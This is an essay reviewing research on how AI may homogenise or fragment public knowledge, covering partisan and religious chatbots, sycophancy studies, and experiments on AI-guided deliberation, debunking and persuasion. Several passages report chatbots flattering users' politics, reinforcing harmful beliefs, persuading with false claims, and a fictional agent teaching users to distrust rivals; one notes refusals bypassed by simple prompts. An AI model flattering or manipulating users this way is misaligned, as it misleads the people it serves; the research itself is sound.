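The paper reports that the 50 per cent discount leaves public knowledge 3.2 times further from the truth, but its printed distances give a ratio of about 4.4. People who learned quickly that the AI's samples were less valuable could make up for a larger discount. The damage was also small if the AI covered everything within two standard deviations. The main version may be too pessimistic for newer systems. In the Copenhagen study, GPT-5 came much closer than older models to the variety of web search, although the two measures are quite different.

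The model's most serious result depends on the assumption that, every ten rounds, a new generation treats the existing range of public knowledge as the full range and looks no further. Without this assumption, the edges of the curve get thinner but the loss does not keep growing. A "generation" could also be a chain of AI systems that summarise one another's work, in which case the loss could build up much faster.

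Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine a different way of losing knowledge in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. When people work something out for themselves, they add a little to what their community knows. An AI that gives good personal advice reduces the need for this effort. According to MIT's summary of the model, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, but very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a tipping point, after which both knowledge and the incentive to learn decline. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that this happens only if people greatly reduce their effort in response to AI and the AI is precise enough. With other parameter values, the same mathematics allows capable AI and shared knowledge to coexist.

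### When shared advice makes people alike

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, worry about a feedback loop that removing AI-written text from training data would not fix. They define AI delegation as letting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing guide an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. If many people do this, even data that comes entirely from humans will reflect earlier AI advice, and so will new models trained on it.

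Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not consider it inevitable that people's decisions will become more alike. They say it depends on six things that researchers could measure:

- how few companies provide the models
- how similar different models' answers are
- how much the systems personalise their answers
- how varied people's questions and circumstances are
- how often people accept the advice
- how closely their actions follow it.

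The last two are similar to λ₂ in the lock-in model. If a population uses several AI systems that make different mistakes, people are more likely to notice when one system is wrong. But different companies' models often give similar answers, so this safeguard is weaker than the number of companies would suggest. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that people could resist by having a second system challenge the first, or by distrusting algorithms. They acknowledge that AI advice could also increase diversity by giving people access to expertise and alternatives they would otherwise lack.

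They also think personalisation may make people's decisions less alike, but Qiu and colleagues argue that it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the lock-in model, R for one user and her own AI is λ₁ × λ₂, or only about 0.01 if trust is 0.11 in each direction. But an assistant that learns mainly from her would give her views far more weight. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a similar loop between chatbots and vulnerable users, which they call bidirectional belief amplification, can reinforce harmful beliefs.

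Nobody knows how common delegation is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies ask people whether they use AI or would be willing to, and few observe whether they rely on it for important decisions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users. Researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some people but not others.

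A trial of the whole loop would also have to include retraining. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss a question with a chatbot or consider it without AI, then train one copy of the model on each group's later opinions. New users would each talk to one of the copies, and the researchers would then give them sound evidence against that copy's view to see whether they changed their minds. Even the group without AI might bring opinions that earlier chatbots had shaped, so the trial would measure the effect of one more cycle.

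## Could people withdraw into separate communities of belief, each with its own AI?

The feedback loops in the lock-in model connect an AI with a whole population or with a single user. An AI could also serve one church, party or movement, learning from its members and answering their questions in the group's own terms. If many groups had such an AI, a country could split into separate communities of belief.

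### A story set in 2028

Ozzie Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines a future in which each political camp relies on its own "reasoning agent", and labels the story "speculative fiction". Trump's supporters use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. Some academics and hedge funds use DR-BAYSIAN, which is the most accurate but is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. DR-MAGA has become very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

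People give these agents money to bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its advantage shrinks. All the agents come to agree on precise facts about the near future. The agents that lose bets also develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or unimportant, or worldviews that are extremely hard to test.

The agents then compete for people who have not yet committed to a camp, because converting a firm believer is much harder. Eventually most people, especially those with money and power, are locked in to one agent and leave more and more decisions to it.

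In the prison example, rival agents would probably give the same forecast of how many prisoners released this year will reoffend by next December, since anyone can check the result. They could still teach opposite views on whether punishment is good in itself, or on what crime would be like in fifty years under a different policy.

The story rests on the argument that competition makes AI accurate only where mistakes are visible and have serious consequences. On other questions, an agent may gain more by keeping its users than by being right. Gooen thinks the same pressures would bring people closer to the truth in many areas. The scenario depends heavily on how much easier it will be for an honest AI to persuade people, which he leaves open. If true claims are much easier to defend than false ones, DR-BAYSIAN should win over most of the undecided.

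Gooen thinks locked-in beliefs are a bigger problem than locked-in values, because he expects beliefs to change values more than the reverse. He gives no example, but someone who learns that fish probably feel pain may start to care how people catch them. But values could influence beliefs just as strongly. A woman whose values lead her to choose DR-JUSTICE will get many of her later beliefs from it, and those beliefs may then strengthen her original values.

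### How a community could close

A group with a shared outlook could become a closed community in five steps:

1. People choose an AI that suits their outlook. PJ Media's *The Rise of Woke AI* (2026), a column on a conservative American website, advises readers to consider an AI's political bent, much as they would when choosing friends.
2. The AI answers within the group's assumptions. Its developer can arrange this through training or, more cheaply, by limiting the documents it draws on.
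3. The AI explains away outside sources.
4. Members have less contact with outsiders, because they take questions to the AI that they would once have discussed with a colleague or neighbour.
5. The developer tunes the next version on the group's own conversations, which makes it fit the group even better.

An epistemic bubble becomes an echo chamber when its members explain away outside sources. Suppose a member is 80 per cent sure that her movement's leader is honest, or odds of 4 to 1. A newspaper then reports that he stole money. She would normally consider such a report four times as likely if he were dishonest, so her odds would fall to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. But if her AI has convinced her that this newspaper would print the story whether or not it was true, she doesn't treat the report as evidence and stays at 80 per cent.

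Human leaders do this too, but they mostly have to prepare general excuses in advance. An AI could respond to each new article within seconds and adapt its reply to each member's doubts.

Distrust of outside AI systems is already part of political argument. David Bozell, president of the right-leaning Media Research Center, said that mainstream chatbots "cannot be trusted", according to Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias*. Such distrust may be a fair reason to check what chatbots say, and it closes a community only if people come to dismiss the chatbots' answers regardless of the evidence.

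### Why comfort matters

A community that keeps its members by force gives them a reason to leave, and a comfortable one does not. Its members may not even notice that it is closed, since people in the sycophancy experiments thought that agreeable chatbots were unbiased. (Whether a contented closed community does anything wrong is a separate question.)

Isolation has also had practical disadvantages, since people who trust only insiders may get worse medical advice or miss news about jobs. If all AI systems agree on checkable facts, as in Gooen's story, those disadvantages could almost disappear. A member could get excellent advice about her taxes and her bad knee from the same AI that misleads her about history. The good advice would also give her a reason to trust it about everything else.

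Dutch Catholics built a fairly closed and often comfortable community long before AI. In the first half of the twentieth century, they could go to Catholic schools, join a Catholic trade union, vote for a Catholic party, read a Catholic newspaper and listen to a Catholic broadcaster. Protestants and socialists had similar networks. In 1954 the bishops forbade Catholics to join the socialist trade union and told them not to regularly read socialist papers or listen to socialist radio.

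This took a great deal of work. Priests visited homes and answered doubts, teachers explained the world in Catholic terms, and editors decided which outside events mattered and how to interpret them. An AI could do much of this at any hour, even for a group too small to support a newspaper. Religion News Service's *Gloo and Faith Assistant partner to build custom AI for churches* (2025), a press release, describes an early version, custom chatbots that answer questions and recommend resources. These chatbots don't replace everyone, since they also put users in touch with staff and volunteers, and an AI can't baptise a child or give a member a job.

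The people who did this work for Dutch Catholics could also change their minds. During the 1960s many priests and Catholic journalists came to question the separation, and it broke down quickly. The Catholic party's share of the vote fell from 32 per cent in 1963 to 18 per cent in 1972. Rising education and television, which brought other groups' programmes into Catholic homes, probably contributed too. A community that had replaced its teachers and editors with an AI would have fewer insiders able to reform it.

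### AI products with an outlook

Several AI products already appeal to people with a particular political outlook. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a rise in alternative chatbots from conservative social media companies. One of these companies, Gab, says it built its chatbot, Arya, with Christian values and conservative principles. President Trump's platform Truth Social launched a test version of Truth Search AI in August 2025, using technology from the AI company Perplexity. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reported that users' results might be limited to a narrow set of outlets that typically support Trump.

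Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, came out in late 2025. One motive, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), was to provide an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia, which critics accuse of a liberal bias. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta describes reporting errors to Grokipedia's chatbot, which fixed them about two weeks later. On Wikipedia, she could have presented evidence to human editors and appealed their decision. People who disagree have to deal with one another on Wikipedia, and a community that moves to an AI-written encyclopedia loses that contact.

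Religious products may have more users than the political ones. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful* describes Magisterium AI, a chatbot that draws on 27,000 documents connected to the Catholic Church. Its developer claims up to 100,000 users a month. Relevant Magazine's *Millions Are Using Christian Chatbots for Spiritual Growth* (2026) reports that some of the largest Christian AI apps have passed 30 million downloads, although many people download an app and rarely open it. Other religions have similar products, such as Deen Buddy for Muslims and AI Buddha.

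Some of the strongest criticism comes from within these communities. Fox Business' *Text With Jesus app draws thousands* quotes a minister who would rather read his Bible himself. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri warns Christians against technology tuned to their own group's biases and asks for tools that help people find out when they are wrong.

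Other groups have formed around a chatbot's persona rather than an existing creed. Adele Lopez's September 2025 essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes people, many of them GPT-4o users, whose chatbots had taken on mystical characters preoccupied with spirals and AI consciousness. Users shared these characters' messages on Reddit, along with prompts for creating similar ones. The essay relies on public posts, so it can't show how many people were deeply involved. These groups are fragile because the company that runs the model can change or withdraw it.

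### How different are the models' politics?

Two leading models can give opposite voting advice. The research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US elections. GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of races.

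The researchers used the interface for software developers and told the models not to hedge. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to choose when asked the same question, but simple prompts could get around this. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* describes another test of 30 races without web search. GPT still chose Democrats in 24, but Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to come largely from its searches and sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of its original answers. This suggests a group could give a general model a strong slant without training its own.

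Without such sources, developers seem to struggle to keep a model in line with its sponsors' views. In June 2026 The Washington Post tested models on more than two dozen political questions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that even Gab's Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, and suggests that shared training data may be one reason.

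The US government had a similar experience with its America.gov chatbot, which contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election on its first day. The Straits Times reported in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* that the chatbot declined to discuss past elections a day later. Nobody outside the government knew whether officials had changed its settings. Shared training may give rival systems some common ground, but whoever runs a system can remove part of it within a day.

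People may get partisan answers even from AI systems that aren't marketed as partisan. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between six AI systems and scripted users who differed only in their politics. The users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides, Grok agreed only with conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position. Claude refused almost everyone, but answered 35 per cent of strongly conservative users without adopting their views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position regardless of the user's politics.

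The effect was much smaller in people's own ChatGPT accounts. About a week after the November 2026 election, Princeton researchers had 167 users in five states ask the same questions with ChatGPT's memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant, according to CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). The figure before the election was 0.10. These users asked about candidates and the administration rather than abortion, and the researchers relied on ChatGPT's memory of them instead of having them state their views. ChatGPT may agree much more readily with someone who has just stated her views and pushes for an answer.

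### What social media experiments found

People had similar fears about social media, but the evidence turned out weaker than many expected. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than 75 per cent from like-minded sources.

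The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For three months around the presidential election, they showed some of them less content from like-minded sources. These sources made up 36 per cent of what this group saw in their feeds, compared with 54 per cent for the others. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

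*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, describes an experiment on X that changed how often 1,256 people saw posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. The changes were about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that different ways of ranking posts also reduced polarisation in a larger experiment with 9,386 people.

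These results fit the distinction between bubbles and echo chambers, because the amount of hostility people see towards the other side seems to matter more than whose posts they see. An AI that draws on one group's sources may therefore do less harm than one that teaches users to despise or distrust everyone else.

Neither experiment rules out Gooen's scenario. The Facebook volunteers were adults with established views, and changing their feeds for three months can't show how twenty years with the same feed would affect someone. People also tend to choose their own echo chambers. In a Niskanen Center interview about the Facebook research, the host noted that some conservative users were in real echo chambers but seemed to have selected them. AI also differs from a feed because it can answer a specific doubt as soon as someone has it. It can also help people understand the other side. *Synthetic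 Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a benefit from talking to a chatbot that plays a typical supporter of the other party.

### What keeps groups in contact

Most AI users use the same few products. In February 2026, 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT and 24 per cent used Gemini, while 8 per cent used Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that about half of adults used no chatbot and only 13 per cent got news from one.

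Party makes little difference to who uses ChatGPT for research. In a survey described in EMI Research Solutions' *The right tool for the right job*, 29 per cent of Republicans, 26 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of independents used it this way. Professionals may be dividing by party sooner than the general public. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports a split among political campaigns, with Claude as "the Democrat tool".

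The undecided may also be harder to reach than Gooen imagines. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 9 per cent of undecided voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15 per cent of those voting Democratic and 17 per cent of those voting Republican. People without strong political views may be less interested in discussing politics with anyone, including an AI.

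But social media also began with a few general platforms and has since divided somewhat. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes Bluesky as the platform of the progressive left, X as leaning right and Truth Social as serving Trump's supporters. AI could divide in the same way if groups come to see the general products as hostile.

Work, markets and family bring together people who use different AIs. A nurse can't choose her patients by their politics, and a daughter who leaves her parents' church may still come home for holidays. These contacts are valuable because they give people reasons to trust an outsider before any argument begins.

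Trade is a weaker protection, because a buyer and a seller can agree on a price and a delivery date without agreeing on what prisons are for. In Gooen's story, the agents trade with one another on behalf of their camps, so business continues even though people in different camps may hardly talk. If AI systems increasingly write people's emails and negotiate their contracts, people could learn less about one another from working together than they do now.

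### Alike within groups, divided between them

Homogenisation and fragmentation can happen at the same time because they involve different comparisons. Suppose a hundred people each hold one of the four views about prisons, and half belong to one church and half to another. The variation in their views, measured in bits as before, divides into differences within each church and differences between the two.

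| Views held in the two churches | Within each church | Between churches | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contain all four views equally | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each contains two views of its own, equally | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Each contains one view of its own | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the middle row, members of each church are more alike than in the top row, and the churches no longer have any view in common. A national survey that didn't record church membership would show no change, because each view would still have 25 supporters. In the bottom row, the country has lost two of the four views and is still completely divided.

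If each church had its own AI, members could be drawn towards that AI's usual answers and form a separate community of belief. Personalising the answers for each member would weaken this effect. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu predict that people will end up in bubbles of one, where even two fans of the same football team no longer share the same facts. That would break up closed communities along with the wider society. A leader who wanted a united group would therefore have a reason to limit personalisation.

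### Signs that separation is under way

Some of the signs are already measurable:

| Sign | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People's politics or religion predicts which AI they use | Little difference by party in ChatGPT use for research, but a reported split among campaigns |
| Groups differ in their trust of AI companies | 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lack confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, with no meaningful gap two years earlier |
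| Systems disagree about settled facts as well as political choices | Five of six systems held firm on climate change and Nazism for every user |
| One system changes its answers to suit the user's camp | Strong for GPT on abortion in scripted conversations, but very small in real ChatGPT accounts |

The trust figures, from Gottfried and colleagues, measure trust in the industry as a whole. Separation would be more likely if each party trusted a different company.

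Other signs need new measurements. Researchers could regularly ask each AI how reliable its rivals are, and check whether it gives specific evidence or tells users to ignore those rivals. They could also record which developers tune their models on a single community's conversations, and track whether people have fewer friends, colleagues and relatives outside their group over time.

The most direct test would be to ask the same people every year to explain an opposing group's position, and have members of that group judge the explanation. Researchers could also ask what evidence would change each person's mind and whose word they would accept. If people could still answer these questions, it would matter much less that they used different AIs. If heavy users of a group's own AI fell steadily further behind similar members who didn't use it, that would be strong evidence that the AI was helping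 to cut the community off from outside views.

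## Can AI help people understand and consider more than they did?

A man who stops believing the moon landings were fake has changed a conclusion, but he hasn't necessarily widened the range of views he can understand and weigh. AI may be able to help people do both, but evidence that it does one isn't evidence that it does the other. Many experiments measure only conclusions, probably because that takes just one rating before a conversation and one after.

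### Twelve minutes on being wrong

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports that a short conversation with an AI raised people's intellectual humility. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Psychologists have usually treated it as a stable trait, and neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy summer camp reliably raised it.

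They recruited 400 Americans and had half of them discuss intellectual humility with GPT-4.1. The conversation had three stages of about four minutes each. The stages follow Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to order learning tasks from remembering an idea to creating something with it:

1. Participants recalled three parts of intellectual humility (knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and being willing to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong) and explained them in their own words.
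2. They applied these ideas to scenarios and analysed their own answers, for example by separating facts from opinions.
3. They made up scenarios, or gave examples of their own, in which humility helps or a lack of it causes problems, and justified them.

The researchers told the model to keep each reply to about 20 to 40 words and ask one open question about what the participant had just said. This is a simple form of the Socratic method, in which people discover gaps in their thinking by answering questions. The other 200 people spent the same time talking to the model about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

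Everyone rated themselves on six statements before and after the conversation, using a seven-point scale.

| Result straight after the conversation | Discussed humility | Discussed something else |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in score | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Rose by more than measurement error | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| Fell by more than measurement error | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The people who discussed humility gained 0.187 points more than the others, and the difference was the same 14 days later. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats, Republicans and independents.

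Mahjabin and Baten call the effect moderate (Hedges' g = 0.46). That figure appears to compare the gain with how much people's scores moved during the study, which was only about 0.4 points. Before the conversation, the standard deviation of people's scores was 0.76 points, and the gain is about a quarter of that. The researchers detected no decay after two weeks, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out the loss of nearly half the gain.

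A bigger problem is that the conversation taught people what the questionnaire asks about. One of the six statements is "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence", and participants had just spent 12 minutes hearing that humble people do this. They may have become more humble, or only learned which answers a humble person gives, which they could easily remember for two weeks.

Mahjabin and Baten reply that behaviour is also hard to interpret, since someone who stays polite in a disagreement may simply dislike conflict. They add that people with higher scores on such questionnaires tend to seek more information and think more flexibly. But those people had not just been coached. Coaching might raise scores without changing the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure, and only a test of behaviour could show whether this happened here.

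### Preparing to disagree with other people

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

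Before the discussion, each group spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some people talked to a chatbot running on Gemma, an open Google model. The chatbot, which was instructed to stay neutral, asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

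The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives credit for things like justifying a position and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had written alone. The benefit came from groups whose members initially disagreed. Writing alone did not detectably improve discussions compared with the video, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions.

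However, the same Gemma model also scored the messages, so people who had just spent seven minutes with it may have picked up phrasing that it rates highly. Li and colleagues report that its scores agreed closely with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages. That makes the problem less likely, but scores from human judges who didn't know how each group had prepared would be more convincing.

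Right after the seven minutes, chatbot users rated their own understanding of the other side's reasons about 0.16 standard deviations higher than people in the other two conditions did. This difference was no longer significant by the end of the discussion, apparently because talking to two other people had taught everyone else much the same thing. The chatbot's main benefit may therefore be preparing people for discussion, which would matter most to those who rarely get to talk to someone on the other side.

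The chatbot also changed when people revised their opinions.

| Preparation | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change by the end (seven-point scale) | Fall in the gap between the most distant members during the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Video | 17.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

People changed their minds by about the same amount whether or not they used the chatbot, so it doesn't seem to have steered them toward a particular view. In the last column, its users also appear to have ended up agreeing with one another somewhat more. If that difference is real, each person may have understood more views while the group came to hold fewer, like the hundred people who all weigh the same four purposes of prison.

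AI can also take part in deliberation. An early experiment, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), gave people AI suggestions for rewording their messages during political arguments. They could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their own words. The conversations improved, and people became more committed to treating opponents as they would want to be treated.

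In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes group statements on political questions. Each member of a small group first writes down their opinion. The system drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the likely favourites. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions often moved closer together.

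The main objection is that the members never talk to one another. Someone can endorse a well-drafted compromise without finding out why her neighbour disagreed with her. Habermas valued deliberation because people have to give one another reasons. The system is also designed to find agreement, and agreement can come too early. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views, so members could at least read them. But the experiments tested whether people endorsed the statements, and people can endorse a statement without being able to explain the views of those who disagreed.

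### Hearing the other side from a machine

People often dismiss an opposing argument because of who is making it. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave 2,116 people messages that argued against their own views. Within each experiment, everyone read the same message, but the researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had.

People thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than the supposed human author, even when that author was an expert on health care. They were also more receptive to a message about vaccination, and more willing to look for further information, when the message came from an AI rather than a social media influencer. In an experiment on gun control, people felt slightly warmer towards the other side if they thought the message came from an AI rather than an advocacy group (40.5 against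 36.0 on the rating scale).

The comparison behind the receptiveness results somewhat favours AI, since influencers and advocacy groups have obvious reasons to take a side. A friend or a respected teacher would be a harder comparison. People may also stop seeing AI as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. The conversations were less persuasive when the researchers had warned people that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. If people come to see AI systems as partisan, they may dismiss what those systems say, much as they dismiss political opponents.

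Openness to a message is also useful only if the message is worth considering. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala told Walsh (2025) that the research does not test whether the information is accurate. Walsh also describes a separate study in which Robb Willer and colleagues found that AI-written political messages had the strongest effect on people who already agreed with them.

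What an AI says and how it says it may affect people's openness more than its reputation for neutrality. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. Counterarguments made people more open to other views when they used evidence instead of emotion and when their tone was respectful. Whether the argument came from a supporter of the person's own party made no significant difference. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views, and their positions became less polarised. However, someone can adopt a less extreme position without understanding either side.

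### Evidence against a single belief

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had a chatbot argue against those reasons. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had assumed that people hold such beliefs out of distrust or loyalty to a group, so brief counterarguments could do little.

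In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations worked. Each person described a theory, an AI restated it as a single claim, and the person rated their confidence in that claim from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers changed one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the fall in belief |
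|---|---|
| They told people that the AI would try to change their minds | Similar |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | Similar |
| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | Similar |
| They made the AI's replies about half as long | Similar |
| They replaced the conversation with one tailored message | Similar |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | Much weaker |

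The facts an AI presents seem to be the main reason it can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. It can supply relevant facts about almost any theory a person might name, and no human debunker knows enough to do the same. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could be about as effective if they had the same evidence available.

Facts should do little for someone in what Nguyen calls an echo chamber, who has learned to distrust everyone outside their group, yet they helped many of these participants. Perhaps many conspiracy believers are closer to being in what Nguyen calls a bubble, and have never heard a good answer to the specific thing that convinced them. But the participants took online surveys and were willing to talk to an AI, and anyone at least 50 per cent sure of a theory counted as a believer. The forum members who decided that Edgar Welch was a paid actor might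 have been much harder to reach.

The AI label doesn't seem to be essential. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought the chatbot was human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar study of 554 people, in which belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories fell further when participants thought they were talking to a person. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' results, since feeling receptive to a message is different from being persuaded by it.

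Someone who gives up a false belief after discussing it with a chatbot has probably learned some new evidence, which widens their view modestly, but they may not judge the next claim any better. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 per cent on average while they used it. By week four, their unaided accuracy on the new items was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start.

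The chatbot may not have caused the decline. Everyone in the study used it, so the study cannot show whether people would have got worse anyway, for example through boredom. When participants judged items at the start of a session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy did not change significantly over the month. The safest reading is that repeated corrections did not teach people to spot fake news, which is disappointing given how much evidence they had seen.

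### Learning about political issues

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics probably want to learn something. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 adults shortly after the 2024 British election and estimated that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

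In one trial, 1,147 people researched issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. In a further trial with 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to flatter users or push them towards one side made no detectable difference to what they believed.

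The result on flattery is surprising, because Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. The results may differ because one study asked mainly about facts and the other about opinions, or because people with a research task ask for information that leaves less room for flattery. Luettgau and colleagues used models that are now several generations old and mostly could not search the web. They also measured whether people agreed with true and false statements, so someone could score well without being able to explain any position on immigration.

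American evidence is similar. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that people researching crime rates and vaccine safety learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, but ChatGPT users understood the material better.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a more specialised tool during the November 2024 election. They gave some Californian voters BallotBot, a chatbot that draws on the state's official guide to its referendums, and gave others a digital version of the guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident, and less-informed voters found it easier to get information. This comes closer to widening people's worldviews, because knowing a proposal's details and the limits of one's knowledge both help a person weigh it. But people could use the tools while answering, so the better answers may reflect what voters could look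 up more than what they understood.

### The same skill can spread falsehoods

The conspiracy experiments are encouraging because people responded to facts. But few people check claims in the middle of a conversation, so they respond to what looks like a fact, and an AI that gives false or one-sided information might persuade them just as well. In another 2026 paper, Costello and a different group of colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

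Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show how persuasive AI can be. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which it was. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000.

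| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best members of the public from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Of the people who at first opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. In a separate experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

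Speed explains much of this advantage. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and just as strongly linked to people's sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone can therefore feel that a conversation has widened her view when she has mostly taken in errors.

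The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by many of the same researchers, with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An organisation that trains a model only to persuade people may therefore mislead them, even without intending to.

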